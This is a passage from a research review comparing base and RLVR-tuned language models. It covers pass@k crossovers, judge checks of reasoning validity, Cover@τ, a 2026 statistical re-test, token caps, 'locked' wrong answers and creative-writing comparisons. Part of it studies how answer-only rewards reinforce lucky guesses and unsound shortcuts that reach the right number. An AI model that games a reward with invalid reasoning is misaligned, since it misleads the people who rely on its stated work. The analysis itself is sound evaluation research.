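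How often the base model reaches the right answer is an imperfect guide to whether its reasoning is valid, though. On one AIME 2025 problem it gave the right answer 160 times, and the judge accepted none of the reasoning. On an AIME 2024 problem it was right only four times, and one of those solutions was valid.

### Could the judges be wrong?

The AIME data can be compared fairly directly with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues. Among problems that the 32-billion-parameter base model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, the judge found a valid chain of reasoning for 7 of 17 in 2024 and 5 of 18 in 2025. Yue and colleagues found one for 5 of 6. Their base model was smaller, they had already removed the problems that were easiest to guess, and they may have judged the reasoning more leniently. With only six problems, chance could also explain much of the difference.

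The judge models probably favour the tuned model somewhat. Wen and colleagues found that the majority verdicts of the DeepSeek judge and gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 had a correlation of 0.76 for the base model's chains and 0.66 for the tuned model's. They attribute the difference to the base model making obvious errors and the tuned model making subtler ones that a judge can miss. They checked by hand the problems on which the base model had a few correct answers but no accepted reasoning. This is a good way to find valid solutions the judge rejected, but it would not reveal bad reasoning the judge accepted. They publish examples from these checks but no error rate.

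The instruction to penalise missing steps may also hurt the base model, which writes much less. Its accepted chains on the training problems had a median length of 862 tokens, compared with 2,266 for the tuned model. One rejected solution to a MATH-500 problem found the correct maximum of an expression by trying a single sensible point, but never showed that no other point gave a higher value. A student in a timed competition might do the same. Calling the solution "invalid" is reasonable if the aim is a proof, but trying a sensible point is different from picking a number at random.

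These biases cannot restore a base-model lead on AIME. Even if the judge accepted every chain that ended in a correct answer, the tuned model would still lead by 27 problems to 26 in 2024 and 26 to 23 in 2025. The gap in valid reasoning also does not depend on a few doubtful verdicts. Some of the tuned model's problems have only one accepted chain, but if a problem needs at least five to count, the tuned model still leads by 20 to 11 in 2024 and 17 to 8 in 2025.

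Wen and colleagues also tested the quality of the reasoning with much less reliance on a judge. They fine-tuned copies of the same base model on chains from different sources and measured each copy's accuracy on AIME. Training on the tuned model's chains brought a copy close to the tuned model's own single-attempt accuracy, while training on the base model's chains brought only small gains. This is good evidence that the tuned model's typical reasoning is better. It is only weak evidence about the base model's best attempt in a thousand, which would have little effect among so many training examples.

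### Why rewarding answers might improve reasoning

It may seem odd that RLVR could reduce lucky guessing, since it rewards a lucky guess exactly as much as a valid solution. Wen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Let p be the probability that the model writes a correct chain for some problem, α the probability that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the probability that an incorrect chain does. The average reward is then

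μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

In GRPO, an attempt's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. For a large group, the average advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct chains, and −p(α − β)/σ for incorrect chains.

If correct reasoning chains reach the right answer more often than incorrect ones, their average advantage is positive and that of incorrect chains is negative. Suppose 10% of chains are correct, correct chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, and incorrect chains do so 5% of the time. The average advantage is then about +2.2 for correct chains and −0.25 for incorrect ones. An incorrect chain that reaches the right answer by luck still gets a high advantage, but most incorrect chains end in wrong answers, which makes their average negative.

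The argument assumes that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, that the group of attempts is large, and that it contains both right and wrong answers. The last two assumptions are doubtful for the rare solutions at issue here. Yue and colleagues used groups of eight. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, more than 99% of such groups will contain no correct answer. Every attempt in those groups then gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing about the problem from them.

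The first assumption can also fail for a particular shortcut. An unsound method that reliably gives the right number earns a positive advantage, so training reinforces it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and found signs of it when they repeated the DAPO training. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question only about 70% of the correct answers had valid reasoning. Their AIME results include similar cases. On one 2024 problem, RLVR raised the number of correct answers from 194 to 666, while the number with valid reasoning went from 23 to 22. On another, correct answers barely changed, from 266 to 263, but those with valid reasoning fell from 175 to 84.

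Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem concerns only the total probability of correct reasoning. That total can rise while an unusual, elegant solution becomes rarer, as long as ordinary correct solutions gain more probability than it loses. So the theorem doesn't rule out the loss of rare excellent solutions, and CoT-Pass@K would not detect it if the model could still solve the problem in an ordinary way.

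### Requiring a minimum success rate

Another way to discount luck is to count only problems that a model solves with some regularity. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's attempts are correct. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but raising τ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the first model's Cover@τ from 100% to zero, while the second's stays at 50%.

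Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

When k is 1, pass@k gives every success rate τ the same weight. As k grows, the weight shifts towards success rates near zero. At k = 1,024, 99% of the weight falls on success rates below 0.45%, so pass@1024 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds.

Their clearest example is a set of probability problems from the OMEGA benchmark, whose test answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved every problem. On a harder version, it was well ahead of the RLVR models at large k, and also on Cover@τ when τ was below 0.01. By τ = 0.025 its score had dropped sharply. (The starting model was an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, so this is a comparison between two stages of post-training.)

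The ranking of training methods also changes with the threshold. Dragoi and colleagues tested five methods on an integration task and five OMEGA tasks, using problems unlike those in training. The methods included GSPO, a variant of GRPO, and KL-Cov, which adds a penalty designed to keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform.

| Cover@τ, % | Integration, τ = 0.2 | Integration, τ = 0.8 | OMEGA, τ = 0.2 | OMEGA, τ = 0.8 |
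|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7 | 39.7 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 66.0 | 48.7 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| PPO | 60.0 | 55.7 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| GSPO | 57.7 | 48.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| KL-Cov | 62.0 | 56.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct answers | 51.7 | 34.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

GRPO ranks first on integration at the lower threshold and third at the higher one. On OMEGA, GSPO rises from fifth to second as the threshold increases. The starting model does badly at both thresholds, and on OMEGA it solves almost nothing reliably.

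However, a reliability threshold excludes rare excellent answers by definition. At τ = 0.2, a brilliant proof that appears once in 100 attempts is excluded along with a lucky guess that appears equally often. The measure also counts frequent lucky guesses. The AIME problem that the base model answered correctly 160 times without valid reasoning would count as solved at τ = 0.1, while the problem for which it produced only one valid solution would not. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that Cover@τ does not check the reasoning and suggest combining it with a measure that does.

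Cover@τ is most useful for predicting what someone without a good selector can get from a model. At τ = 0.5, for instance, it gives the share of problems on which most attempts agree on the right answer, so a simple majority vote would find it. Someone with a proof checker could use the one good proof in 100, but a threshold of 0.2 excludes problems the model solves that rarely. If the aim is only to exclude luck, Schumann and Riezler's comparison with the guessing rate is a better way to set the threshold. On AIME, the threshold based on uniform guessing would be about 0.1%, far below any in the table.

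### How much of the lead survives

On AIME, the base model's lead disappears when the reasoning is checked, at least for the one pair of 32-billion-parameter models that Wen and colleagues examined closely. This weakens the most widely cited examples of the crossover, because researchers most often drew 1,024 samples on AIME24.

Guessing is a less convincing explanation for the base model's lead over the SimpleRL-Zoo version on Minerva. Many Minerva questions are about physics and have free-form answers, which are harder to guess than a whole number below 1,000. Wen and colleagues found no gain from RLVR on Minerva even when they counted only valid reasoning. They attribute this to DAPO's training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. If they are right, the result shows a limit of that training set, but it gives no reason to dismiss the base model's successes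 as luck.

Code provides the strongest evidence that some crossovers are real, because lucky guesses should be very rare there. Yue and colleagues found that the starting model, which had already been tuned, was ahead at large k on LiveCodeBench and two other programming benchmarks. But the result depends on the model. Wen and colleagues sampled AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its starting model up to 1,024 times on six versions of LiveCodeBench, and the RLVR model stayed ahead on most of them. Another RLVR model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also stayed ahead of the same starting model on the latest version, and its lead at large k came entirely from the medium and hard problems.

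## The 2026 re-test: which crossovers hold up and what causes them

Besides lucky guesses, chance is another reason to doubt a crossover. The base model's lead at large k usually depends on a few problems, so new samples might reverse it. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, checked this by drawing new samples from public models, including the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. The paper is a single-author preprint from Texas A&M University, so its results need some caution until someone else replicates them.

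### Why error bars cannot establish a crossing

A crossover requires the tuned model to be truly ahead at some small k and truly behind at some larger k. Researchers who report uncertainty usually draw a separate error bar at each k, which accounts only for the chance of being wrong at that point. Someone who checks 128 points for a loss has many more chances to mistake noise for a real one.

The points are also far from independent. The estimates of pass@60 and pass@61 come from the same responses to the same problems, so a batch that happens to favour the base model raises the whole right-hand end of its curve. The base model may therefore lead at fifty consecutive points because of a single chance result.

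Yang's test works with the difference between the two curves. If the starting model solves a problem with probability p and the tuned model solves it with probability q, the difference is

D(k) = average over problems of [(1 − p)^k − (1 − q)^k],

which is positive when the tuned model is ahead. To find out how much chance could move this curve, a computer gives every problem a random weight, recalculates the random part of the whole curve, and repeats this 4,000 times. Each problem keeps the same weight at every k, so the simulated curves wobble in the same connected way as the real one. The result is a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. A crossing counts as supported only if the band is completely above zero at some k and completely below zero at a larger one.

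A standard correction that treats every k as a separate test would miss too many real losses. In one simulation, it detected a real loss 11% of the time, compared with 22% for Yang's method.

### Nine public models

Yang first tested nine public RLVR models on 1,000 problems, half from MATH-500 and half from the data used to train DeepScaleR, one of the nine. Six of the nine curves visibly crossed. The last column of the table below gives the probability of seeing at least this much evidence of a loss if the tuned model were never truly behind.

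| Model after RLVR | First k at which it trails | p-value for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 0.017 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5 14B | 34 | 0.15 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5 32B | 34 | 0.050 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 0.41 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 27 | 0.029 |
| ProRL 1.5B | 56 | 0.20 |

Only the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model met the full standard for a crossing, and only narrowly. The top of its band fell below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Testing four models at the 5% level also gives up to a one in five chance of at least one false positive. After a correction for this, the strongest of the four SimpleRL-Zoo results needed a p-value below 0.0125, but its p-value was 0.017. None of the six visible crossings remained significant after the correction.

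The crossings may still be real. Yang estimated that the test on ProRL had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as the one in the data, and that raising the chance to 80% would take about 8,000 problems. The re-test also used different problems from Yue and colleagues, so it does not settle whether the 9-point gap on Minerva was real. The re-test does show that a visible crossing on 1,000 problems is weak evidence by itself.

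Adding problems improves the chance of detecting a loss much more than adding attempts at the same problems. A test with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per problem from each model would detect DeepScaleR's loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% for a test with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts. Both tests require about a million responses in total. Many of the best-known pass@k curves instead come from 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME24.

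### Running out of tokens

Experimenters cap the length of each response, and a response that reaches the cap before giving an answer counts as wrong. RLVR often makes a model's reasoning shorter or more disciplined, so the cap tends to hurt the starting model more. Yang used three caps to test both DeepScaleR and its starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning.

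| Token limit | Starting model cut off | DeepScaleR cut off | Difference at k = 1, points | Difference at largest k, points | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible, unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Supported |

Every row uses the same models and problems. The 8,000-token cap hid a crossover by cutting off the starting model's long attempts before they could succeed. It also made RLVR look much better at k = 1, where about 60% of the apparent gain disappeared once both models had enough tokens.

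A token cap can also make the curves cross. Suppose two models reason equally well, but one runs out of tokens on 30% of its attempts. The other will lead at k = 1 for that reason alone, and its lead will shrink as k grows, because a model that runs out of tokens on one attempt may finish on the next. If the leading model also has a small real weakness on a few hard problems, the curves will cross.

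On programming problems, a tight token cap reversed the result. At 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their starting model on a single attempt, with no supported loss at larger k. At 2,000 tokens, the starting model hit the cap on half its attempts and the RLVR models on 61% to 82% of theirs. Both RLVR models trailed it at every k up to 64.

A cap of 32,000 tokens can still cut off responses. In a separate experiment in *GlyphBench* (2026), a base model hit that cap on 22.55% of its attempts at reasoning puzzles, compared with 6.54% after reinforcement learning. But the cap is a poor explanation for the SimpleRL-Zoo crossings on the larger Qwen models, because fewer than 2% of those base models' responses reached even a limit of 8,000 tokens.

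### The test on 1,060 new problems

For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, mostly from OlympiadBench and the Chinese university entrance exam, and removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data. Yang fixed the analysis plan before sampling began. Each model made 128 attempts per problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. All four RLVR models started from distilled reasoning models rather than raw base models.

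In the table, a problem is "lost" if the starting model solved it at least once in 128 attempts and the RLVR model never did. "Gained" is the reverse.

| Model after RLVR | pass@1, before → after | Lost | Gained | Difference at k = 128, points | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 60 → 68 | 33 | 12 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL 1.5B | 60 → 72 | 33 | 11 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 74 → 80 | 14 | 22 | +0.8 | No |
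| Skywork-OR1 7B | 74 → 78 | 22 | 21 | −0.1 | No |

Both smaller models have crossovers that remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. DeepScaleR first falls behind somewhere between k = 11 and k = 61, and ProRL between k = 12 and k = 63. The losses are small, about 2% of the problems, but they appear at numbers of attempts that people can easily run.

The starting model still ran out of tokens on 7.8% of its attempts, compared with 0.7% for DeepScaleR. A higher token limit could only have increased the starting model's lead at large k. It might also have erased DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1, but the crossover would still be supported even if 83% of the failed, unfinished attempts had ended in correct answers. On the 342 problems where neither model ever ran out of tokens, there was no supported loss. These are probably the easier problems, though, since hard ones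 tend to need long reasoning, and the difference at k = 128 was a single problem.

Model size may not be the cause, because the two smaller models share one starting point, the two larger models share another, and the training recipes also differ. The results therefore don't establish that larger models are safe. Any test problems in the 7-billion-parameter models' own training data would also have helped those models after RLVR. The result extends only to 128 attempts. Wu and colleagues sampled the same two pairs of models much more heavily on other benchmarks and found more losses than gains for both pairs.

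The AceReason row also shows that looking for a crossover can miss lost answers. That model stayed ahead at every k but no longer solved 14 problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem, and shows that these losses can occur without the average curves crossing.

### Following the curves to 4,096 attempts

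Because public models differ in many ways, comparing them reveals little about which part of training causes a loss. Yang therefore trained five models from the same base model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math. Yang trained four with GRPO on 8,000 problems, three of them with groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts per problem and one with a weaker KL penalty. For the fifth, Yang used supervised fine-tuning on the 1,405 of those problems that came with reference solutions.

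The test used 3,000 new problems, and every model first made 256 attempts at each. On 700 of the problems, at least one model succeeded no more than eight times. Yang then drew 4,096 fresh attempts per model on those 700 and assumed that every model would solve the rest at large k.

All four GRPO models fell behind the base model between 178 and 234 attempts, and at 4,096 attempts they still solved 10 to 17 fewer of the 3,000 problems. The fine-tuned model never fell behind, and at 4,096 attempts it solved 24 more problems than the base model.

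The evidence is stronger for the fine-tuned model's lead than for the GRPO losses. The fine-tuned model's band stayed above zero at every k. Only the GRPO model with groups of eight had a supported crossing, and at k = 4,096 the bands for all four GRPO models included zero. The four models also share a base model, a training set and a set of test problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

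The fine-tuned model performed better at large k but improved less on single attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy rose by about 12 points, roughly half the 23-point gain of the GRPO model with groups of eight. The training data also differed, because fine-tuning used solutions that the model had not written itself. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same data.

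These training runs were short, with 17 to 30 times fewer updates than DeepScaleR or ProRL. Longer training might produce larger losses, as it did in the Omni-MATH run by Yue and colleagues, but these runs were too short to test that.

Yang also tried to predict the results at 4,096 attempts from the first 256, with little success. The statistical model predicted that GRPO with groups of four would be ahead and the fine-tuned model behind, and both predictions were wrong. A problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 has about a 77% chance of no successes in 256 attempts, so it is hard to distinguish from one with a rate of one in 100,000. At 4,096 attempts, the first is almost certain to be solved and the second has only a 4% chance, so claims about performance at that scale need to be tested with that many attempts.

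### Equally hard problems, opposite outcomes

The usual explanation for a crossover is that RLVR makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), for example, suggests that training pushes the success rate towards 100% on some problems and lowers it on others. If difficulty alone determined whether a problem became easier or harder, two problems that the starting model solved equally often would have similar success rates after training.

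Problems that a model solves equally often before RLVR often have different success rates afterward. ProRL's starting model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RLVR, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. To check whether this was luck, Yang split the 128 attempts into halves. ProRL solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and didn't solve the second in either. Across the 1,060 problems, 38% of ProRL's results were outside the range that should have contained 95% of them if difficulty alone determined the outcome. Similar tests gave the same result in all 20 of Yang's comparisons, including some on code and some with models from outside the Qwen family.

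This divergence lowers pass@k even if the average success rate does not change. For example, a model that solves each of two problems with probability 0.01 per attempt has a 92% chance of solving each within 256 attempts. If training raises one probability to 0.0199 and lowers the other to 0.0001, the average is still 0.01, so pass@1 does not change. But the chance of solving the first problem within 256 attempts rises only to 99%, while the chance of solving the second falls to 2.5%, so pass@256 drops from 92% to 51%.

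Yang estimated how much of the crossing this effect explains by calculating what would have happened if every problem had changed by the average amount for problems of its difficulty. In that calculation, ProRL's crossing disappeared. DeepScaleR's moved from about k = 23 to k = 51, so the effect seems to explain much of DeepScaleR's loss but not all of it.

### Locked onto a wrong answer

Yang calls a problem "locked" if the starting model solved it at least once and the RLVR model never did, with the same number of attempts. In the comparisons where the curves crossed, about 2% to 3% of problems were locked. When Yang removed the 33 locked problems from the clean test, DeepScaleR went from 2.0 points behind at k = 128 to 1.2 points ahead. That result follows from arithmetic, though, because the difference between the models at the largest k is the number of gained problems minus the number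 of lost ones, so removing every loss can leave only gains.

The results on the other hard problems are more informative. According to Yang, training raised the average success rate at nearly every level of difficulty. On the clean test, the starting model for DeepScaleR and ProRL solved each of 95 problems between one and eight times in 128 attempts.

| Outcome for the 95 hard problems | DeepScaleR | ProRL |
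|---|---|---|
| Solved more often | 43 | 46 |
| Solved equally often or less, but at least once | 20 | 21 |
| Never solved | 32 | 28 |

Slightly fewer than half of the problems became easier, but the average still rose because the gains were often large. When the RLVR models still solved a problem that the starting model had solved exactly once, they solved it a median of seven times.

The losses also look more serious in the table than in the "2% to 3%" figure. Most of the 1,060 problems were never at risk, because the starting model solved them often. Among the problems it solved only rarely, about a third had no correct answers left in 128 attempts. Some of that is chance, since going by the observed success rates, a second test of the unchanged starting model would also miss about 13 of the 95.

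Chance cannot explain the most persistent cases. In the earlier test at 16,000 tokens, ProRL had 22 locked problems, and Yang drew 4,096 more attempts at each. ProRL still failed on 13 of them after 4,352 attempts in total. The starting model had solved every one of those 13 at least once in 256 attempts, and even one success in 256 would normally mean about 17 in 4,352.

On locked problems, the RLVR models usually finish their reasoning and repeatedly give the same wrong answer. More than 99% of responses ended normally with a clearly marked answer. The most common wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of responses on the clean test, and 88% on ProRL's 22 locked problems at 16,000 tokens. On similarly hard problems that DeepScaleR could still solve, the figure was 32%. In about half the cases Yang checked for DeepScaleR, the repeated answer was already the starting model's most common answer.

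One of the locked problems removes a region around each corner of a unit cube and asks for the remaining volume. Each region has volume 9/250, so subtracting all eight leaves 89/125. But neighbouring regions overlap slightly along the cube's 12 edges, so the correct volume is 179/250. The starting model got this right once in 128 attempts, with reasoning that accounted for the overlaps. DeepScaleR answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. In one of them, it identified a point that belonged to two regions, but then dismissed the overlap and returned to the simpler calculation.

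The controlled runs produced a similar case. A probability problem required the bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance. The base model gave the correct bound once in 256 attempts and more often assumed a normal distribution, which gives a different number. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers to 39. None of the four GRPO models gave a correct answer, and more than 80% of their answers assumed a normal distribution.

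These are among the clearest published examples of training removing a rare good answer. They fit Zhou's proposal that RLVR can commit a model to the wrong approach before it has seen a rare correct one, although difficulty alone does not predict where this will happen.

Two kinds of error could have inflated the total. Yang scored only final answers, so some of the starting model's successes may have been lucky guesses like those that Wen and colleagues found on AIME, although blind guessing is very unlikely to work on free-form answers. A problem with a wrong answer key would also look locked, because the trained model would keep giving the true answer and never get credit. Yang re-marked DeepScaleR's 4,224 responses to its locked problems with a more lenient checker and found no missed matches, but that check cannot show whether the key itself is right.

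### Supplying the start of a correct solution

If a model has only stopped choosing the right approach, giving it the beginning of a correct solution should help, as it did on Zhou and Li's Countdown puzzles. Yang tested this on nine of ProRL's persistently locked problems for which the starting model had produced a complete solution with the correct answer. ProRL received openings of different lengths from each solution and continued each opening 32 times.

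| Tokens supplied | Correct continuations |
|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | 0 of 288 at each length |
| 512 | 2 of 288 |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 |

(One solution was too short for the last two rows.) Even with 4,096 tokens, ProRL usually returned to a wrong answer, and on five of the problems it never succeeded. The overall rate of 17% depends heavily on one problem, where all 32 continuations were correct. On the other problems, 12 of 224 continuations were correct, or about 5%.

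Yang concludes that the wrong answer draws the model back throughout the solution, not only at the start. That seems plausible for these problems, but they are a small and extreme sample, chosen because thousands of earlier attempts had failed. The median solution was 5,813 tokens long, so the 4,096 tokens supplied might end before the decisive step. It would help to know how often the starting model succeeds from the same point. If it also fails most of the time, the supplied text may not contain enough of the solution. If it usually succeeds, RLVR has made ProRL worse at completing a correct argument as well as at finding one.

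## Poems and stories: picking the best of many base-model drafts

A reader has to pick the best poems. In 2022, three friends asked code-davinci-002 for poems and chose their favourites, which Hachette Book Group published as *I Am Code* (2023). OpenAI had built the model for writing computer code and had not given it the training that later made ChatGPT polite, so it was close to a raw base model.

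### Ten thousand poems, fewer than a hundred in print

Of the three editors, Brent Katz was a journalist and podcast producer, Simon Rich was a humorist and screenwriter, and Josh Morgenthau ran a farm. None was a poet, and Katz admitted that they "were not what you would call experts in poetry," according to Kirkus Reviews. According to *First ever AI-written poetry anthology is bleak and alarming*, a 2023 New York Post article, they had to sift through more than 10,000 poems in less than a year and chose fewer than 100. They printed those without changing a word.

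The editors steered the model as well as choosing among its poems, so this was not simple best-of-n selection. The radio programme This American Life reported in 2024 that they first showed the model poems it had written in the styles of great poets, picking ones they liked. They then told it to continue in its own voice, about its hardships, joys and ambivalence towards humans. In *The tortured ‘I’ in AI*, an extract from the book in Daily Maverick, Morgenthau adds that they later just told the model which of its poems they liked best and asked for more like them. Each round of choices therefore changed what the model wrote next, and Morgenthau accepts that rewarding the cheerful poems might have produced a different book. The anthology shows what a base model and some persistent readers can produce together, but one in a hundred isn't the rate at which the model writes a good poem from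 a plain prompt.

The editors thought much less of tuned models. Morgenthau writes that by the time ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had made it "as polite and predictable as possible", and he prints four of its lines about humans to show how cloying it could be. *As an aspiring screenwriter, AI comedy is good but not good enough* (Nikcevic, 2024) summarises an essay in which Rich similarly argued that ChatGPT writes bad jokes because its makers designed it to be unthreatening.

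These comparisons are unfair to ChatGPT because they set its ordinary answer to a short request against poems selected over a year. Nobody asked ChatGPT for 10,000 poems, encouraged the strange ones and printed the best hundred. It might still have lost, but the anecdotes cannot show that its best poem was worse than code-davinci-002's best.

The book's poems had a mixed reception. Sharon Olds, a Pulitzer Prize-winning poet, told the editors she would put the model on the waiting list for a graduate writing programme. Selmer Bringsjord, a researcher who has long doubted that machines have minds, called the poems "really phenomenal." Kirkus Reviews thought poetry fans would find the book infuriating. An essayist in PN Review (2024), a British poetry magazine, found it so boring that its contents were hard to remember from page to page. The essayist also asked Google's chatbot Bard for a poem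 and thought the result was terrible, but this again compared one tuned output with a carefully selected book.

### A contest between three models

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) cites the anthology's editors as saying that poems get worse with newer, more heavily tuned models. Its source, the This American Life broadcast, is less clear on this point. Most of the remarks about flat, boring chatbots come from the reporter, David Kestenbaum. Rich calls code-davinci-002's jokes "sub-professional" but says some jokes from a newer, also unreleased model were good enough for the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Nobody on the programme says how much post-training the newer model had received.

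West and Potts ran a more controlled comparison of three versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's instruction-tuned model, and Tulu 3, an openly published alternative trained with demonstrations, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. They gave each model a plain request for a four-line poem on an everyday topic, with no examples, and repeated it until the model had produced 20 poems of the right length.

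The contest covered four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones) and used five poems picked at random from each model. People recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, saw two poems at a time and chose between them. Some judged which was more original, others which was more pleasant and others which they preferred. Because these tasks were separate, the question about originality could not influence the one about preference. There were 60 comparisons for each combination of topic and quality, or 720 in all.

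To turn these choices into a ranking, West and Potts used a variant of the Bradley-Terry model. In its basic form, the model gives every poem a positive strength s and assumes that poem i beats poem j with probability

s_i / (s_i + s_j).

A computer then finds the strengths that best explain the recorded choices. The poem with the highest strength wins, even if it was never compared with some of the others.

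| Contests won, out of four | Base model | Meta's tuned model | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original poem | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant poem | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most preferred poem | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the models' poems were interchangeable, the base model would have a one in three chance of winning each contest and would win all four about once in 81 times. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for its four wins on originality. The pleasantness and preference rows are less informative, because by chance it would win no pleasantness contests 20% of the time and at least one preference contest 80% of the time.

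In the full rankings, the base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, where 8 would be average. So raters usually preferred the tuned models' poems, although a base-model poem came first on one topic.

A single win is very weak evidence, though it fits the pattern we would expect if the base model were usually worse but occasionally better than anything the tuned models wrote. With 60 comparisons among 15 poems, each poem appeared only about eight times per contest, so one or two votes could decide first place. West and Potts interpret the win as a sign that opinions of the base model's poems vary a lot. They designed the contest to find winners because people usually judge art by its best examples, but the best of five poems is a poor guide to how good the best of 500 would be.

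### Why preference and originality came apart

West and Potts also compared the rankings with each other. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Averaged over the four topics, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. By chance, the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 15 poems typically differs from zero by about 0.27, and an average over four topics by about 0.13. Preference and pleasantness are therefore probably related, but the correlation between preference and originality is too small to distinguish from chance.

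Preference tuning uses judgments much like these. If raters give no credit for originality, tuning gives the model no incentive to keep producing original poems that they find unpleasant. But a correlation of zero also gives it no incentive to avoid original poems in particular. Tuning is more likely to worsen the best of several drafts, because five nearly identical poems give a reader hardly any more chance of finding an original one than a single poem does.

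The raters' indifference to originality therefore can't by itself explain the base model's sweep. Supervised fine-tuning on conventional assistant prose may have contributed, but the contest did not include models from the intermediate training stages.

### Original or merely odd?

Raters may have mistaken oddity for originality. A model that chooses its words more erratically will produce more strange lines, and a rater asked only which poem is more original may pick the strange one whether or not it works. In the same paper, West and Potts show that the base model is also harder to beat at rock-paper-scissors, but that game takes only unpredictability, which isn't enough to make a good poem.

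*I Am Code* shows how hard it can be to tell a good poem from a model failure. When the editors asked for a poem about hiding loneliness, the model returned a string of ones and zeros. One reader might take this as a clever joke about a machine concealing its feelings, and another as a malfunction. In another poem, the model repeats "my creator is dead" line after line, then does the same with "HELP ME". Morgenthau describes such poems as a revelation. But base models often get stuck repeating a phrase. This fault can look like despair in one poem and like a broken program in another, as when the editors asked for something cheerful and the answer ended with "I am the god" repeated indefinitely.

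The mix of poems in the contest may also have helped the base model. Ten of the 15 poems on each topic came from two chatbots that, as West and Potts observe, seem to share a style. Anyone who judged several pairs would have seen the base model's poems as the unusual ones. They might not have stood out against ten poems from other base models.

West and Potts partly answer this. They argue that no one has shown that crowd preference tracks artistic merit, and that it seems to follow pleasantness, so a low preference rank does not mean a poem is bad. Their printed examples also suggest that the base model was not just choosing words erratically. Its coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within." The chemistry is muddled, but the poem has an idea and sticks to it. Both tuned models wrote about aroma and morning.

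If crowd workers are unreliable judges of whether a poem is good, they may also be unreliable judges of whether it is original in a sense poets would care about. A further contest could test whether the raters were rewarding that kind of originality or just oddity, by including poems from a tuned model at a high temperature or base-model poems with their lines shuffled. If those also won on originality, the raters would be rewarding oddity. West and Potts included neither, so their result supports only the conclusion that tuning these models made their poems seem less original to ordinary readers. It does not show that the lost poems were better.

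### Expert readers have not made the comparison

Poets, writers or editors could settle more of this question by comparing base-model drafts with tuned ones without knowing which is which, but a search of the research literature found no such study. Neither the Prolific raters nor the editors of *I Am Code* are a substitute. The editors were not poetry experts and had no comparable pool of tuned poems.

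Crowd workers are a poor substitute for experts in judging poems and stories. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from graduate writing programmes compete against three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, while the 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing. A poem's low rank on Prolific is therefore weak evidence of how a poet would rank it.

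After Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, the experts reversed their preference and chose the AI writing 62% of the time. The experiment did not test a base model separately, so it cannot show whether earlier training had removed good writing. But fine-tuning is itself a kind of post-training, and the experts judged the writing much better after it, which suggests that the choice of training texts matters a great deal.

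*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) has a design close to that of the missing contest. It collected 1,400 very short stories from seven models in two families, including the base models and versions from successive stages of tuning. Each model wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, in the same plain format, but the judges were language models. Human experts could read the same stories, and 20 drafts per prompt would at least give them more to choose from than five.

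### How much more surprising is human fiction?

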